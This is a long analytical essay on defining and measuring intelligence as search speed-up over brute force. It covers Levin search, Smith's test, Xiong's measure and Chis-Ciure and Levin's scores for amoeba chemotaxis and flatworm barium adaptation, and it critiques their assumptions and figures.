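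But c_p is at least 40·2^(m+1), where m is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, this is more than 10^302 steps. The algorithm also ignores fast programs that nobody can prove correct. If a program is provably correct but has no time bound that is quick to compute, the factor of 5 becomes 5 + d_p, and d_p is exponential in the length of the program. The algorithm cannot be applied to a problem without an exact specification.

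Chedid proposed a variant that supposedly takes only about m²·t_p(x) steps, with no exponential term. However, the variant does not examine m-bit proofs until its time limit reaches 2^m, and his calculation assumes that t_p(x) is at least as large as the time limit at which the search stops. When t_p(x) is smaller than that limit, the exponential wait remains.

### Whether the factor 2^l is avoidable

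Trevisan gives a short argument that a universal search whose slowdown grew only polynomially with program length would prove that P = NP. For every satisfiable formula, there is a program that contains a satisfying assignment and prints it. The program's length and running time are both roughly the length of the formula, so such a search would find the assignment in polynomial time. The same argument applies to the exponential term c_p in Hutter's bound.

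Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a lower bound that does not depend on P versus NP. It applies to searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, meaning how much of a target sequence it reproduces. These include Levin search and evolutionary methods. In one family of problems, a program has k unknown binary choices and scores zero until all of them are right. A search by score then needs (2^k + 1)/2 tries on average, the same as brute-force search over all 2^k combinations. A method that uses the target sequence directly can work out each choice with a few arithmetic operations.

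Scores that reward partial success greatly shorten the search, as the clicks do on Simon's safe. In a second family, the score rises whenever all the choices in a block are right. With 20 choices, the best possible search by score takes 11 tries on average if each block is a single choice, 63 if each block has five choices, and about 524,000 if all 20 choices form one block. The search in Silva's examples takes exponentially many tries because it relies on a score that doesn't reflect partial success.

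### What universal search implies for measurement

Chedid writes out Levin search in fewer than ten lines of pseudocode. On every solvable problem with a quick verifier, it is at most 4·2^l times slower than any solver of l bits, and this factor stays the same as the problems grow. If solvers are ranked by how their speed-up grows with problem size, ignoring constant factors, none can rank above Levin search. Any solver that ranks below it could tie with it by spending half its time on Levin search, which slows its own work by a factor of two.

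Levin search even gets credit for algorithms that other people and systems discover. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula, which can be used to find one by fixing the variables one at a time and recounting after each. Levin search is at most a constant factor slower than this procedure, so it was a subexponential method for satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in 1973, 53 years before anyone proved that such a method exists. If P = NP, it has also solved these formulas in polynomial time since 1973.

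An asymptotic measure would give an even cruder universal search the same rating as Levin search. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe one that lists all programs and gives every second step to the first program, every second remaining step to the next, and so on. A 20-bit program might be number 500,000 on this list, where its slowdown is about 2^500,000 instead of the 2^20 of Levin search. But Hutter points out that the crude method is at most a constant factor slower than Levin search, because Levin search is itself a program on the list.

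This is a strong objection to asymptotic speed-up as a measure of intelligence, but it does not apply to speed-up measured on actual problems. In a year at a billion steps a second, Levin search completes phase 53. By then it is certain to have found a 1,000-step solver only if the solver is at most 43 bits long, about five characters of code. For a 10-byte solver, the factor 2^l alone amounts to 38 million years at that speed. A system that solves such a problem in an afternoon has an advantage that an asymptotic measure leaves out.

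The bound means that a solver l bits long can beat Levin search by at most l + 2 bits of log speed-up on any problem with a quick verifier. For a one-megabyte solver, this margin is about 8 million bits. If checking is quick, the highest possible log speed-up on a problem with n-bit answers is roughly n bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that Levin search beats brute force unless the answers are longer than about 8 million bits. For shorter answers, the theorem allows the solver's entire log speed-up to come from what is in its code.

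Silva's own search system, which combines search by score with methods that infer parts of a program from the data, found generating programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences. One was a 74.5-bit program that outputs the first 500 cells of the middle column of Rule 30, although for a program of that length the factor 2^l in Levin's bound corresponds to more than 600,000 years at a billion steps a second. Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into a search removes at most one bit of searching. Learning can supply such structure, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) calculates that shortening a solution's description by one bit halves the time a universal search needs to find it.

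Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove theorems, so he thinks brains must have a fairly universal and efficient built-in way of guessing. It would have to describe good ideas in very few bits, because every wasted bit doubles the search time.

However, the number of bits needed to express an idea depends on the programming language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) recounts that Levin proposed a standard universal language and thought its program lengths would exceed those of other natural choices by no more than several tens of bits. Apparently nobody used it. Even a 30-bit difference would change the running time of Levin search by a factor of about a billion, so a solver's advantage over Levin search depends on the language chosen.

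Measuring a speed-up over brute force does not require choosing a language for describing programs, because one can count the steps of both methods on the same machine. The measured speed-up holds only for the problem sizes tested, so no test could reveal the asymptotic advantage of the new 3-SAT algorithm that Szeider examined.

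## Defining intelligence by success on problems with checkable answers

Levin search works on any solvable problem with a quick verifier, and some definitions of intelligence also rely on such problems. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1991) defined intelligence in terms of rapid success in an apparently immense search space. Smith objected in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006) that humans are not intelligent by this definition, because they cannot break AES encryption.

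AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that scrambles messages with a secret key of at least 128 bits. Anyone who has a message in both plain and scrambled form can check a guessed key almost instantly by encrypting the plain version and comparing the result with the scrambled one. Breaking the cipher is therefore a search problem with a quick verifier and at least 2^128 candidates. Trying 2^128 keys at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve every problem of this kind quickly, so Smith wanted a definition that compares a solver with what other programs can do.

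The objection is a little unfair. Lenat and Feigenbaum did not require success in every immense search space, and someone who finds good chess moves has some of the power they describe. But they did not say which search spaces count, or how to treat failure on a problem that nobody can solve. The mathematician Smith instead proposed a test with a definite score.

### Smith's test

The test has a problem generator, a solution checker and an entity under test, which can be a person, an animal or a program. Each round goes as follows:

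1. The generator produces a problem P_k, along with secret data D_k that only the checker sees.
2. The entity submits as many trial answers as it likes, and the checker scores each one.
3. The last answer before the entity asks for the next problem counts. Its score S_k is a whole number, zero or higher, that depends on the problem, the secret data and the answer.

The entity's result after time T is S_1 + S_2 + … + S_K, where K is the number of rounds completed by then. The generator and the checker must both run in polynomial time, and the generator may use random bits. Problems and answers are strings of bits in no particular language. The entity never sees the generator's program, so it has to use the scores to work out what the problem is.

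The secret data let the generator build a problem backwards from its answer. For example, it can tangle a closed loop of string with random moves, and the problem is to decide whether the result is equivalent to the original loop. The checker then has the answer even though it cannot solve such problems itself.

In one of Smith's examples, the generator scrambles a Rubik's cube with D random moves, and a solution of M moves earns 12D/(1 + M) points, rounded up. With D = 20, a 20-move solution earns 12 points and a 40-move solution earns 6. In an hour, a solver who takes a minute to find each 20-move solution earns 720 points, while one who takes ten seconds to find each 40-move solution earns 2,160.

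Smith's score does not include a comparison with brute-force search, but one can add it by scoring brute-force search in the same way. If every problem is worth one point and both solvers solve every problem they are given, the ratio of their scores after a long time is the speed-up. For example, a thief who knows the first digit of every bicycle lock opens ten locks in the time random guessing takes to open one, and so scores ten times as many points.

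Each pair of generator and checker is a separate test. One entity is more intelligent overall than another if, as T grows without limit, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. If each does better than the other on some tests, they have no overall ranking.

### Why the test problems are in effect those in NP

A fair test needs an endless supply of problems, and programs must be able to generate the problems and score the answers quickly. Smith concludes that the usable problems are essentially those in NP. Some of Smith's examples seem to lie outside NP. For example, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but the question of whether it has a proof of at most 500 pages is in NP.

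Smith treats identifying the problem as another NP problem. The generator is a fast program, so anyone who guesses its code and its random bits can quickly check the guess against the rounds so far. Ordinary intelligence tests often have no such check. Someone who has to continue the sequence 1, 3, 7, 13 could say 21, because the terms are n² − n + 1, or 19, because they are every second prime if 1 counts as a prime. Smith also justifies 17 and 25. If a short program generates the sequence, the right answer is that program's next output. With enough terms, the shortest program that fits them all will give the right continuation.

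NP covers a lot of intellectual work. For example, a fast solver for all of NP could look for a theory of physics of at most 100 pages, together with a proof of at most 500 pages that the theory's predictions match a given set of observations.

Every NP problem translates into 3-SAT, but Smith rejects a test made up only of 3-SAT formulas. Translation can turn typical instances of one problem into very unusual formulas, which a random sample of formulas would hardly ever include. A test with only the hardest problems would also fail to distinguish two solvers that both do poorly on them but differ widely on easier ones.

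### Perfect scorers and universal competitors

Smith calls a program a "godlike superintelligence" if it gets the maximum score on every test in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no such program exists, because a test can consist of NP-complete problems. Under the same assumption, no program can always get within a constant factor of the maximum in polynomial time, because even that is NP-complete for some optimisation problems.

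A program can eventually become perfect if the generator uses no random bits and reveals the answers. The program tries possible generators one after another until it finds one that agrees with every round so far, and it makes only finitely many mistakes before it settles on the right one. Truly random bits rule this out. If the answer in round N has to match N fresh coin tosses, a program that gets one guess per round has an expected total score of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds one point, although the maximum possible score grows without limit.

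Smith's main theorem therefore compares a program with its rivals instead of with a perfect scorer. A uniformly asymptotically competitive intelligence (UACI) is a program that in the long run does at least as well on every test as any given polynomial-time rival, while using at most a constant factor more computing time. Smith proves that one exists by describing how to build it. In each round, the UACI adds another candidate program to its collection, estimates what each candidate would have scored on the problems so far, and answers with the best one. It spends half its time on the best candidate and half on the search, and it can reduce the search's share as the test goes on. Each candidate must first compute a time limit from the length of its input, which guarantees that it runs in polynomial time.

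Levin search starts over on each problem, whereas the UACI keeps the best program it has found. Like Hutter's algorithm, it therefore does most of the search only once. But the amount of searching grows exponentially with the length of the rival program. There are about 10^12 programs of 40 bits, so a UACI that adds one candidate per round may need a trillion rounds to reach a particular one. For a rival of 80 bits, or ten bytes, it may need 10^24 rounds.

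Smith admits that the obvious versions of the UACI are useless in practice. Yet no polynomial-time program can rank above it under his definition, because the overall ranking depends only on what happens as T grows without limit. As with Levin search, this objection does not apply to scores after a fixed time, such as an hour, because a UACI would do very badly in that time.

### Whether the exponential delay is avoidable

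Smith argues that no better construction could avoid the delay in the worst case. In Smith's example, each problem is a message, and the right answer is its encryption under an AES-like cipher with an N-bit key. A rival program with the key in its code gets full marks from the first round. Any program that quickly caught up with every such rival would have broken the cipher. Smith assumes that breaking it takes about 2^N steps on average, which is no better than trying every key.

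Whether this assumption holds depends on the design of the cipher. In a simple design, a message passes through N stages, and each bit of the key chooses one of two scrambling steps for its stage. An attacker with a message and its encryption can run the message forwards through the first half of the stages in every possible way, run the encryption backwards through the second half in every possible way, and look for a match between the results. For a 56-bit key, this takes as much work as 2^28 full encryptions instead of 2^56, a speed-up by a factor of about 270 million. Making every stage depend on the whole key prevents this attack.

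The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not refute the assumption for the ciphers that Smith describes. One can write the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for the intermediate steps of the encryption as well as for the key. A cipher with an N-bit key and N stages of about N steps each needs about N² variables. For a 1,000-bit key, that is about a million variables, and the new algorithms' exponent is about 970,000 if the hidden constant is 1, compared with 1,000 for trying every key. An algorithm would need an exponent below √n, where n is the number of variables, to be faster than trying every key.

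The assumption does fail for ciphers that encrypt in very few steps. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity mentions an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux about problems that a machine could solve in T steps if it always guessed right. An ordinary program can solve them in time

2^O(T (log log T)³ / √log T).

Here T is the time it takes to write down a key and test it. If T is proportional to N, the exponent grows more slowly than N, so for long enough keys the attack is faster than trying every key. If T is proportional to N², the formula gives no advantage over trying every key. Smith's argument requires only one family of ciphers that resists attack, and it allows encryption to take quadratic time, so the 3-SAT result does not refute it.

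Some other cryptosystems, based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are more vulnerable. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from Smart, gives a compact encoding for these systems. The 3-SAT method then yields a subexponential attack on them, though it would start to help only at astronomical sizes.

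AES has keys of fixed length, so a statement about growing N cannot settle how secure it is. The new algorithm would not help in practice either, because Szeider found that it is still an exhaustive search on formulas far larger than one for a 128-bit key. The best evidence that AES is secure is that attempts to break it have failed. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on a version of AES-128 with seven of the usual ten rounds. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits, but still needs an impractical number of chosen messages.

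Aumasson (2026) suggests in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. The same model did much better against HAWK-512, a proposed digital signature scheme. Its attack reduced the estimated security from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, a log speed-up of at least 20 bits. The attack exploits a symmetry that nobody had noticed, so failed attempts are weaker evidence of security for a new design than for an old one.

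### Solving some instances far more cheaply than the general problem

A solver that cannot handle every instance of a hard problem may still do very well on many of them. In *Exceeding Computational Complexity*, Xiong (2023) measures intelligence by the share of instances on which a solver does well. One example problem is to divide the numbers 63, 48, 932, 266, 671, 47, 110, 82 and 39 into two groups with the same sum. Xiong starts with an arbitrary split, with sums of 1,309 and 949, and swaps 266 for 110 to get 1,153 and 1,105. The first group is now 24 above the target of 1,129, so he swaps 110 for 47 and 39, which add up to 86, and both groups then sum to 1,129.

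This took three tries. There are 256 ways to split the list and two of them work, so a blind search without repeats takes 257/3 tries on average, or about 86. The speed-up is about 29, ignoring the arithmetic used to choose the swaps.

Xiong defines Z as the resources that a program covering every instance needs in the worst case. An agent solves an instance intelligently if it has a special program for that instance that needs only on the order of log Z resources. The agent's intelligence is the fraction of all instances that it solves this way. If Z is 2^N for a list of N numbers, log Z is N, so to solve a list of 100 numbers intelligently, an agent would have to split it in a small multiple of 100 steps instead of about 10^30.

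A speed-up that falls short of the threshold doesn't count under this measure, so an agent that cuts 2^1000 steps to 2^100 scores no higher than brute-force search. There are also infinitely many lists of nine numbers, so the share has no meaning without a rule for how often each list comes up, which Smith's problem generator provides.

The definition also doesn't count the resources used to find the special program, so an agent that happened to have a program that just prints the right split would count as intelligent. Xiong wants the search for the special program to use few resources too, but argues that no fixed program can carry out such a search. A fixed finder and the programs it finds would together cover every instance, so the combination would need Z resources, like any other general program.

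That is true only of the worst instance. A fixed program can try a quick method first and then fall back on exhaustive search, which at most doubles the worst-case running time if the quick method runs for no more than Z. The program can still be very fast on most of the instances it is given, as conflict-driven clause learning is on many practical formulas. Xiong's conclusion that the agent needs "subjectivity" therefore doesn't follow. Xiong also concedes that nobody has built the kind of agent the proposal requires.

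### Problems without a cheap verifier

Smith claims that anything able to score well on these tests is intelligent, even if it can do nothing else. But people also work on problems whose answers no program can score. Smith's examples include composing a good tune, understanding human language, explaining the birth of the universe and protecting a city from floods. Speed-up can't be measured on these problems either, because without a verifier a brute-force search has no point at which to stop, and so there is no baseline for comparison.

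A human listener could act as the verifier for tunes, but working out the baseline would require knowing what share of possible sound files are good tunes. A thousand listeners who each judged one file a minute, day and night, would judge about 500 million a year. There are 2^10,000,000 possible sound files of ten million bits, so the listeners could not even estimate that share.

Problems that are easy to check can also give a misleading picture of difficulty. A commenter on a blog post by Yudkowsky (2008), *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, compares composing a good tune as a ten-million-bit file with writing ten million identical bits. Only two strings pass the second test, so a correct first try has a log speed-up of 9,999,999 bits over random guessing, which a few lines of code can achieve. Many more strings are good tunes, so the highest possible log speed-up for composing is smaller,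 although composing takes far more intelligence.

Smith replies that in chess, the entities can play each other while the tester only checks that their moves are legal. This works for any contest with clear rules, but it ranks the players only against each other. Smith rejects letting the entities judge each other's work in cosmology because if six of them share the same weaknesses, they may give each other high marks and vote down two that are much better.

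For cosmological theories and flood plans, Smith would agree beforehand on criteria that a program can check. A plan might have to keep every street dry in a given simulated storm and stay within a budget. This is a good reply once somebody has chosen the criteria. But deciding which storm to prepare for, and which neighbourhoods to protect first, is a large part of the planner's job. A plan can also meet every criterion and still be bad because of something nobody thought to list.

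Smith accepts that tunes and human languages need human judges, and excludes both from any test meant to be fair to nonhumans when no humans are around. As a result, two entities with the same scores count as equally intelligent even if only one can write a tune. Smith adds that a fast solver for NP problems would be a good composer anyway. Given many compositions rated from 1 to 10, it could find the quick-to-compute formula that best fits the ratings, then search for tunes that score highly on it.

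Such a solver would be useful to a composer, but the test would check only how well the formula fits past ratings. Searching a huge space for the highest predicted rating tends to turn up tunes that the formula overrates, and only new listeners could identify them.

There is no comparable reply about the choice of a goal. In Smith's test the checker sets the goal, and an entity that thinks the problem isn't worth solving scores zero. Yudkowsky wants a definition of intelligence to give credit for creative shortcuts, and points out that in real life nothing forbids a player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board. A checker that accepts only legal chess moves would reject this, even if the player wanted to win only as a means to something else.

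Smith recognises that finding a good statement of the problem is often a large part of solving it, which is one reason the test gives the entity no statement of the problem. Working out a hidden rule from examples and scores is a real skill, and few other tests demand so much of it. But the rule already exists, and the entity can see from its scores how close it has come. Smith offers his own paper as an example of finding a problem statement, but when he wrote it, no checker could have scored a definition of intelligence.

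## Measuring intelligence as cost saved over a random walk

Smith's test is open to animals, but it needs answers that a checker can verify, and an amoeba crawling towards food gives none. To score the amoeba, an observer has to decide what problem it is solving, which moves it can make and when it has succeeded. In the philosophy journal Synthese, Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a standard way to write down these decisions for living things of any size. They then divide the cost of a random walk through the problem by the organism's cost.

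Biologists and philosophers have long disputed whether organisms without brains can think. Some biologists say that single cells learn, remember and decide. The philosopher Fred Adams objects that this turns the words into metaphors, and Carrie Figdor objects that it ignores how such abilities evolved in each lineage. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope their measure will restart progress in the dispute, because researchers can calculate and test it.

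### Five parts and a ratio

The starting point is the framework that Newell and Simon developed for human problem solving. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend it so that a problem space has five parts:

- the states that the system can be in, including its starting states and its goal states
- the operators, which are the elementary moves from one state to another, each with a cost
- the constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves
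- the evaluation, a function that rates how good each state is for the system
- the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the system can take into account.

The random walk picks among the allowed moves with equal probability at every step. Search efficiency is then

log10 (expected cost of the random walk / expected cost of the agent).

For the bicycle lock, the states are the 1,000 settings, and a move could be turning one dial by one digit. From a random start, a random walk takes an average of 1,381 turns to reach the right setting. A thief who knows the setting and turns each dial the shorter way averages 7.5 turns. The speed-up is 184, so the thief's search efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, is about 2.3. The cost can also be measured in seconds, joules or molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel.

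Chis-Ciure and Levin chose a random walk as the baseline because it isn't tied to any species and can be defined for a cell, a tissue or a robot. A standard based on human or mammalian performance would assume from the start that brains are what matter. The random walk must have the same states, forbidden moves and costs as the agent, since an unfairly handicapped baseline would make any organism look intelligent.

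They also argue that the score adjusts itself for difficulty because a larger space raises both costs, but this is only partly true. On open ground, a directed crawl takes time proportional to the distance, while a random walk takes time proportional to the square of the distance, so the same amoeba scores one point more when the food is ten times as far away.

Because the score is the logarithm of a speed-up, the scores of successive stages add up only if their speed-ups multiply. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to add scores to work out how much each level of a body contributes. But the costs of successive stages normally add, so their speed-ups don't multiply. An amoeba that crawls to one food patch and then to another, with a speed-up of 175 each time, has a speed-up of 175 for the whole trip, so its score stays at 2.2 instead of doubling.

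### An amoeba crawling towards food

In the first worked example, the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* follows a rising concentration of a chemical, cyclic AMP, to food 100 micrometres (µm) away, about ten times the cell's length. For the baseline, Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a random walk over a distance L as L²/D, where D is the random-motility coefficient, a measure of how quickly cells that crawl without direction spread out. They take D to be 30 to 40 µm² per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They put the steering cell's time at 100 seconds, so the speed-up is 150 to 200 and the search efficiency is 2.2 to 2.3.

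However, covering 100 µm in 100 seconds requires a speed of 60 µm per minute, and these amoebae are much slower. *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae* measured normal cells moving towards cyclic AMP at about 11 µm per minute, with a directness of 0.83 (1 is a straight line). At that speed and directness, the trip takes about 660 seconds, and the score falls to 1.4. The Synthese paper's own description of how the amoeba moves also rules out 100 seconds. The cell extends a pseudopod, a temporary foot about 3 µm long, roughly every 15 seconds. Even if each pseudopod carried the cell forward by its full length, 100 µm would take 33 of them, or about 500 seconds.

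The baseline has problems too. The motility figures come from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021), which reports 40.2 µm² per minute in air with 0.4% oxygen, but 19.2 at the normal 21%. With the lower figure, the random walk takes about 31,000 seconds and the score is 1.7.

Even an undirected amoeba does not move blindly. *The Roles of Signaling in Cytoskeletal Changes, Random Movement, Direction-Sensing and Polarization* describes its wandering as a search strategy in which the cell keeps roughly the same direction for about nine minutes. If the cell chose a new direction at random for every pseudopod, D would be only 9 µm² per minute and the random walk would take 67,000 seconds. A cell that always goes straight takes 500 seconds, which is a speed-up of 133 and a score of 2.1. This score is close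 to the published one because both the cell and the random walk are four to five times faster in the published figures.

All these estimates use L²/D. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another convention, L²/(2D), would lower the score by 0.3, and they take this small change as a sign that the measure is robust. But both formulas estimate how long a wandering cell takes to get 100 µm away from its starting point in any direction. Finding the food takes longer, because most directions lead away from it, and how much longer depends on the size of the dish. Suppose the food is a patch of radius a in the middle of a round dish of radius R, and the cell starts at a distance r from the centre. If the dish is large, the expected time is about

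(R²/2D) · ln(r/a).

With a = 10 µm, r = 100 µm and a dish 1 mm in radius, this is 115 times L²/D, which adds 2.1 to the score. A dish 10 mm in radius adds 4.1, although the amoeba crawls to the food in the same time as before.

The amoeba's own cost also depends on its surroundings. In *A Stochastic Description of Dictyostelium Chemotaxis*, Amselem, Theves and colleagues (2012) tracked cells in cyclic AMP gradients whose steepness ranged over four orders of magnitude. The cells moved fastest and most directly at an intermediate steepness. A cell's search efficiency is therefore specific to the gradient it was measured in, and would be lower in one that is too shallow or too steep.

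### A flatworm regrowing its head in barium

In the second example, from *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues kept flatworms in water with barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells. Within three days, about 83% of the worms lost their heads. They then grew new heads that tolerated barium and were complete by day 37. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms had lost this tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again. In the tolerant heads, the activity of about 2,700 of 138,026 known gene sequences had changed.

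It is not obvious how the worm's cells find out which genes to change. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* considers it unlikely that flatworms met barium often enough in their evolution to have a built-in response to it. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the adaptation as a search and calculate its efficiency as follows:

1. Suppose that tolerance requires a change in ten of the 2,700 genes. There are 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten.
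2. A worm without a head has about 10^5 stem cells. Suppose each tries one new combination per division cycle, which takes 30 hours.
3. Trying every combination once then takes 5.6 × 10^22 cycles, or 6 × 10^27 seconds.
4. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds. The speed-up is about 2 × 10^21 and the search efficiency 21.

The published text also describes this saving as "ten-billion-fold", which doesn't match the calculation.

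Nearly all of the score comes from the first step, where the number of combinations contributes 27.7 points. The stem cells working in parallel take away 5, and the 37 days, at 30 hours per cycle, take away another 1.5. Only this last figure depends on how long the worm took, and a worm that took a year would still score 20.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the 5.6 × 10^27 combinations works. If a billion of them worked, the score would fall by 9, to about 12, although working combinations would still be rarer than one in 10^18. If one combination in a billion worked, the score would be 2.5, close to the published score for the amoeba. If one in three million worked, blind search by the stem cells would take 37 days and the worm would score zero.

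Nobody knows the true share of combinations that work, but Emmons-Bell and colleagues found that using drugs to block either chloride or calcium channels kept the original heads from degenerating in barium. Blocking TRPM channels took away the tolerance of adapted worms. A change in just a few genes may therefore be enough. If tolerance requires changes in three particular genes, and changing seven others does no harm, about one in 27 million ten-gene combinations would work, and the score would be 1. If only two particular genes had to change, the stem cells would probably find a working combination in the first cycle.

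The other assumptions also have large effects. This table shows how the score changes when we vary one assumption and keep the rest as published.

| Assumption | Search efficiency |
|---|---|
| As published: 10 genes out of 2,700 | 21.3 |
| 5 genes must change | 8.6 |
| 20 genes must change | 43.7 |
| Any of the 138,026 sequences could be involved | 38.4 |
| Only 132 genes could be involved | 8.0 |

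The figure of 132 comes from a newer experiment by Michael Levin's group. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, exposed the same species to barium and measured gene activity in each worm separately. Compared with untreated worms, 69 genes were more active and 63 less active. This count is not strictly comparable with the older one because it covers whole worms rather than only heads. The experiment also included worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium, and 42 of the 132 genes had changed in those worms too. If only the other 90 genes count as candidates, the score is about 6.

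When the list of candidates is the genes that changed, a worm that makes fewer unnecessary changes has a shorter list and, oddly, a lower score. If a worm changed exactly the ten genes it needed, there would be only one combination to try, so blind search would succeed in the first cycle and beat the worm.

Chis-Ciure and Levin call the score of 21 a minimum because the calculation leaves out genes whose changes were too small to detect and everything that cells adjust after reading a gene. This is a fair argument that there are more combinations than the calculation counts, but it does not make the score a minimum, because the expected length of a blind search depends on the share of combinations that work.

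It is also unclear how much searching the worms do. Of the twelve barium-treated worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues compared, ten had one pattern of gene activity and two had another. The researchers say that two worms are too few to establish a second solution, but that the data do not fit individual worms finding many different solutions. They also suggest that the response may be "intrinsically encoded". Measuring gene activity destroys the worm, so nobody can follow a single animal and count the combinations it tries.

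### How the description changes the score

A general objection to the measure is that the same problem can be correctly described in more than one way, and the choice of description changes the score even if the agent does exactly the same thing. The thief who knows the setting of the bicycle lock scores 2.3 if the moves are turns of a dial. If the moves are tries, the thief scores 3, because random picking takes 1,000 tries and the thief takes one.

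The choice of cost matters in the same way. If wandering and directed crawling use ATP at the same rate, an amoeba has the same score in ATP as in seconds. But if changing direction uses extra ATP, the amoeba's score is higher in ATP than in seconds, because a random walk changes direction far more often.

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider a piece of cortex with 10^4 neurons and 10^6 synapses. The random walk could be over synaptic strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. They note that each choice shifts the score by a constant, which can be very large. There are about 10^301,000 states if every synapse is either strong or weak, but about 10^3,010 if every neuron is either firing or silent. With one goal state in each case and the same cost for the agent, the scores differ by almost 300,000.

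A finer description raises the score if it also narrows the goal. In the flatworm calculation, the goal is one particular combination of genes, although the worm only needs a head that survives. Extra detail that doesn't narrow the goal leaves the score unchanged. If the bicycle lock had a fourth dial with no connection to the shackle, there would be ten times as many settings but also ten times as many that open the lock, so random picking would take as many tries as before.

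The worked examples also depart from their five-part descriptions. In the amoeba's description, the states are about 500 patches of the cell's surface, but the calculation uses the cell's position in a dish. In the flatworm's, the states are cell densities and voltages along the body, but the calculation counts combinations of genes. Neither calculation uses the horizon. Chis-Ciure and Levin put it at one step for the amoeba and about 22,000 for the flatworm, and interpret the difference as greater predictive depth. But the flatworm's figure comes from dividing a six-hour phase of its stem cells' cycle into one-second steps, and one-hour steps would give a horizon of six.

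### The reply, and which comparisons survive

Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate much of this objection. They write that the score is only as good as its null model, and that comparing species without stating the modelling choices would be hand-waving. In their view, the measure's strength is that it requires researchers to state these choices and shows how much each one matters. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, which they build on, already treated problem spaces as dependent on the observer. Chis-Ciure and Levin also concede that a high score alone doesn't establish cognition in Adams's sense, which requires inner representations that can be wrong.

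The flatworm example partly supports the reply. Since every assumption is a number, a critic can replace 2,700 with 132 and see the score drop from 21 to 8. Nobody could do that with a vague claim that flatworms solve problems cleverly. But stating the assumptions doesn't show which of them are right. Two researchers could state all their assumptions, make no errors and still give the same worm scores of 2.5 and 21. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the Synthese paper yet, and the critics it discusses were writing about earlier work.

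A comparison between two agents is still valid if they face the same states, moves and costs. The cost of the random walk is then the same in both scores and cancels out, so the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the agents' costs. For example, if one worm regrows its head in 23 days and another takes 37, the first scores 0.2 higher regardless of which genes are on the list. But the random walk adds nothing to this comparison, which requires only the two regrowth times.

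The baseline would be most useful for comparing organisms that face different problems, but it doesn't cancel out in those comparisons. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to place amoebae, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on one axis. Most of the difference between the amoeba's score of 2 and the flatworm's 21 comes from comparing a distance in a dish with a count of gene combinations, so the scores aren't evidence that the flatworm is more intelligent. Ordinary algorithms can score as high as the flatworm.

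Even on a shared course, the ranking can depend on the cost. Skoge, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *A Worldwide Competition to Compare the Speed and Chemotactic Accuracy*, describe a race through mazes one millimetre long, in which fourteen laboratories entered either *Dictyostelium* amoebae or human cells that resemble white blood cells. The human cells averaged 18 µm per minute and the amoebae 8. Yet one team's amoebae made up 48 of the first 100 cells to finish, compared with 19 for the best team of human cells. The winners were slower but followed the gradient more accurately. If an amoeba and a human cell get through the maze in the same time at these average speeds, they have equal scores in seconds, but the amoeba has crawled less than half as far and scores 0.35 higher in distance. (The conditions were not quite identical, since the two kinds of cell followed different chemicals at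 different temperatures.)

If each cell's own random walk serves as its baseline, as in the amoeba calculation, greater speed lowers the score. If two cells turn equally often but one moves twice as fast, the faster cell reaches the food in half the time. However, its random-motility coefficient is four times as large, so its random walk takes a quarter of the time. Its speed-up is therefore half that of the slower cell.

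### The Soma cube, a search space one can count

The baseline is much easier to define for a puzzle. The Soma cube has seven pieces, each made of three or four small cubes, that fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. It has 240 solutions if rotations and mirror images count as one. In *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025) used the puzzle to measure how much different strategies shorten a search. A state is a partly built cube, and a move adds or removes a piece. From a sample of states, they estimated an average of 29.28 possible next moves per state (95% confidence interval 27.84 to 30.72). There are fewer possible moves as the cube fills up.

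Their baseline is a random depth-first search. It puts pieces in random empty positions, backs up when nothing fits and tries something else. They then added strategies that imitate how people handle the real puzzle:

- Fill the cells in a fixed order, or fill the bottom layer first, as gravity encourages people to do.
- Give up on any state with an isolated hole of one or two cells, because no piece is small enough to fill it.
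- Work next on the empty cell that has the fewest possible placements.
- Jump to stored partial assemblies, called landmarks, that lead to many solutions.

To compare the strategies, Kardeş and colleagues count the number N of states that each search generates and convert it into an effective branching factor b, defined by

1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N.

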